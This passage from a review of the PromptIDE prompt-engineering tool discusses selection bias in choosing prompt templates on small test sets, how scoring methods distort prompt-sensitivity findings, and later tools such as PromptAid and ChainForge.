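The same effect inflates the best template's score. If each of the 18 templates in the earlier news-sorting example had a true accuracy of 60%, the highest-scoring one would get almost 16 of the 20 examples right on average, or 79%. A user who picked it for that score would find it only about 60% accurate on new articles. The effect is again smaller when templates fail on the same examples, but it grows with every template the user adds.

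PromptIDE's larger test partly solves this problem. The team describes a user running it to check whether they have tuned the prompt too closely to a small batch. If the 100 examples are new, any luck the winning prompt had on the small batch won't affect its new score. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 70%, the margin of error also falls from about 20 points either way to about 9. The larger test can therefore distinguish a 70% prompt from a 50% one, but not from a 65% one.

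However, the larger test is an independent check only the first time a user runs it. The paper recommends studying the errors in that test, changing the answer choices and rerunning it. A user who does this repeatedly is again choosing the best of many prompts, but on a larger batch. If ten versions each had a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best would score about 77% on average.

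One well-motivated change, like replacing "Technology" with "Science" for AG News, is much less worrying than ten speculative ones. A journalist with a hundred labelled documents would still be wise to set some aside until the wording is final.

### The scoring rule

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates error caused by the choice of examples and prompt wordings from error caused by the scoring method. Averaging over more examples and wordings reduces only the first, so researchers also need to try several scoring methods or report how much the result depends on the one they chose.

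In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies comes from how answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first ranked the options by log-likelihood, much as PromptIDE does. They then had the models write out their answers and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

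The difference was large for Gemma-2, an open model with nine billion parameters, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, about what guessing achieves with four options, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring and half a percentage point with the judge.

Scoring needs to accept correct answers in unexpected forms, and using a model as judge is one way to do that. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues instead used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with the judge.

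This could explain much of what PromptIDE showed about answer words, including the mismatch between "Science" and "Technology" in AG News and T0-3B's inconsistent ranking of "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". If the team had let the model write its own answers and graded them by meaning, some of these errors might have disappeared.

The question-mark result is harder to explain this way, because removing the question marks changed neither the answer words nor the scoring rule, yet sensible instructions then beat misleading ones. Punctuation might have influenced which form of an answer T0-3B was more likely to produce, so scoring could still play a part. But the templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* are paraphrases that all describe the right task, so the study doesn't address why a question about grammar worked so well.

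Ranking the answer options can also hide a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that the correct option only has to stay slightly ahead of the others, even if a change of wording greatly alters what the model would write. Sadrieh trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on many tasks, mostly with several prompts per task, and tested them on new tasks. For all four, the gap between the best and worst prompt templates was smaller when scoring was based on ranking the options than when it was based on comparing written answers with a reference.

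The two findings are compatible because the models differed. Hua and colleagues used general-purpose models that could phrase a correct answer in many ways. Sadrieh's models, like T0, had learned the expected answer formats from prompts in the PromptSource collection. The ranking in PromptIDE may therefore have exaggerated T0-3B's sensitivity when the answer words were poorly chosen and understated it when they were well chosen.

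### Stable averages, unstable answers

Better scoring doesn't eliminate the effect of wording. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers from all 12 templates to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that templates hardly matter. But on the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

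Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They gave 13 models reworded versions of factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92 to 98% of a sample.

Overall accuracy usually changed by less than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Results for individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings of that question.

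In one case, a small Qwen model had the same accuracy by both measures, 16.9%, because its gains and losses cancelled out, but the results differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the study counts separately on factual questions. But an even smaller Qwen model's results also differed on 23% of mathematics problems, where an answer could only be right or wrong. GPT-4.1's results differed on only 4.9% of the same problems, but on 13.9% of the questions in a test of obscure facts.

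Two prompts with the same accuracy may miss different documents. This matters to a journalist who needs to find every document that cites a certain case. It matters less to an analyst who wants to know what share of company filings mention a debt, as long as the errors cancel out.

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, whereas a PromptIDE user rewords the template around them. Sadrieh's thesis studies the effect of changing the template, using PromptSource templates and 11 datasets, including RTE. For each example, Sadrieh took the gap between the scores of the best and worst templates, then averaged these gaps. The thesis compares this average with the gap between the best and worst templates on the whole dataset. The two figures would be equal if the same template were best on every example and the same one worst.

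On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that different templates suited different examples. On RTE, the share ranged from 55% to 70%, depending on the model. HellaSwag was the exception at 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example. The measure uses only the best and worst result for each example, so a single odd answer among fifteen templates can raise it.

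Suppose that, in the 14-against-10 result, the better instruction was right on six examples the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on two. The instructions would then have given different results on 8 of the 20 examples, or 40%, although their overall scores were only 20 percentage points apart. Half of the variability would be interaction, close to Sadrieh's average.

So when someone chooses a prompt by testing on 20 examples, the winner depends on which 20 they use. A batch with more examples that suit a different template could reverse the order. Taking several of the leading templates to the larger test is therefore safer than taking only the winner. Even the best template overall will fail on some documents that a rejected one would have handled correctly. Asking the model the same question in several ways and combining the answers can help, but each extra prompt adds to the cost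 of running the model.

### Feedback from two colleagues

The evidence that people can use PromptIDE is even weaker. Strobelt and colleagues report feedback from two people in their own group of prompting experts, but no controlled study with the journalists and analysts the tool was meant for. They designed it by discussing these users with the language researchers on the team.

The two colleagues liked the confusion matrix and the table of top-ranked tokens, which helped them find better answer words. They also found it useful to preview many variations and copy a promising one to the refinement section.

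Their main complaint was about the limit on template variables. One of them added a q4 variable to a template and couldn't find anywhere to enter its wordings, because PromptIDE supports only three variables and didn't show the limit. They also objected to red underlining, which looked like an error warning, and to technical labels such as "frequency > 5 | avrg rank < 5" on the main screen.

If an expert gets stuck on q4, a journalist would probably struggle too, and would also have to learn some Jinja. But the feedback doesn't show how often such problems occur, or whether people write better prompts with the tool than without it.

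The team noticed that users tended to ignore the more complex charts and took quickly to simple ones that had a clever calculation behind them. The table of top-ranked tokens produced the most common "Aha!" moment. This is plausible, since the table gives users a specific word to try, but it is an impression from development, and the paper doesn't report how many users had one.

### Suggestions and free-form answers

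Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. PromptIDE handles only tasks with a known set of answers, so it can't evaluate a summary, for example. It also leaves users to work out how to improve a prompt. The team hoped that a future version could suggest changes or highlight the words that mattered most, but the methods they considered required too much computation for large models at the time.

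Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2023) built PromptAid, a tool that suggests changes to a prompt. A user can click on a word to see possible replacements, ask for paraphrases of the whole prompt, or have the tool add solved examples. In one demonstration on AG News, replacing "label" with "topic" and then accepting a paraphrase raised accuracy from 60% to 80%.

PromptAid also tests prompts on 20 examples, so an increase from 60% to 80% means 16 correct answers instead of 12. Its makers chose that number to keep feedback fast with slow models, and they couldn't calculate scores in advance for prompts users hadn't written yet. Suggestions help people think of new wordings, but they also worsen the selection problem by adding candidates to test on the same 20 examples.

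Mishra and colleagues compared PromptAid with a plain interface in a controlled study. The plain interface had one box for the template and another for examples. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of language models used both tools. They rated PromptAid as less mentally demanding and were more confident in the prompts they wrote with it. The study didn't include PromptIDE, so it can't show whether PromptAid's suggestions improve on PromptIDE's approach. The researchers also don't report how accurate the students' prompts were on new data, so it's unclear whether their greater confidence was justified.

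*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to fixed answers. The tool sends many prompts to several models at once, displays the written replies side by side, and lets users score them with a simple rule, a short program or another language model. This allows many more tasks, but users who write a crude rule may reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, as Hua and colleagues warned.

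ChainForge's makers observed 21 people in the lab and interviewed eight others who had already used the tool or its code in their own work. About half of the lab participants, especially those with little experience, never got beyond trying out prompts and reading the replies. They had only one session with a new tool, but the result is a concern for PromptIDE, because its users are protected from prompts that score well by chance only if they go on to the larger test. In the interviews, the makers also found a need they hadn't anticipated. Many people were using ChainForge to prototype ways of processing data, so they cared about exporting and sharing results.

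Li and Klinger's *iPrOp* (2025) went further toward automation. The system proposes variations of a prompt and shows informative examples, the model's predictions with explanations, and performance scores. The user still chooses the prompt and can refine it further. In Li and Klinger's evaluation, the resulting prompts improved task performance.

Later tools have addressed both of PromptIDE's acknowledged limits, but many of developers' needs remain unmet. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) listed 50 things that software developers need to know when they change a prompt. They compared the list with 72 research and commercial tools, including PromptIDE, PromptAid and ChainForge. Sixteen of the needs were not addressed by any of the tools, and four of those were among the most important to developers.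 Even where a suitable tool existed, most developers did the work by hand.
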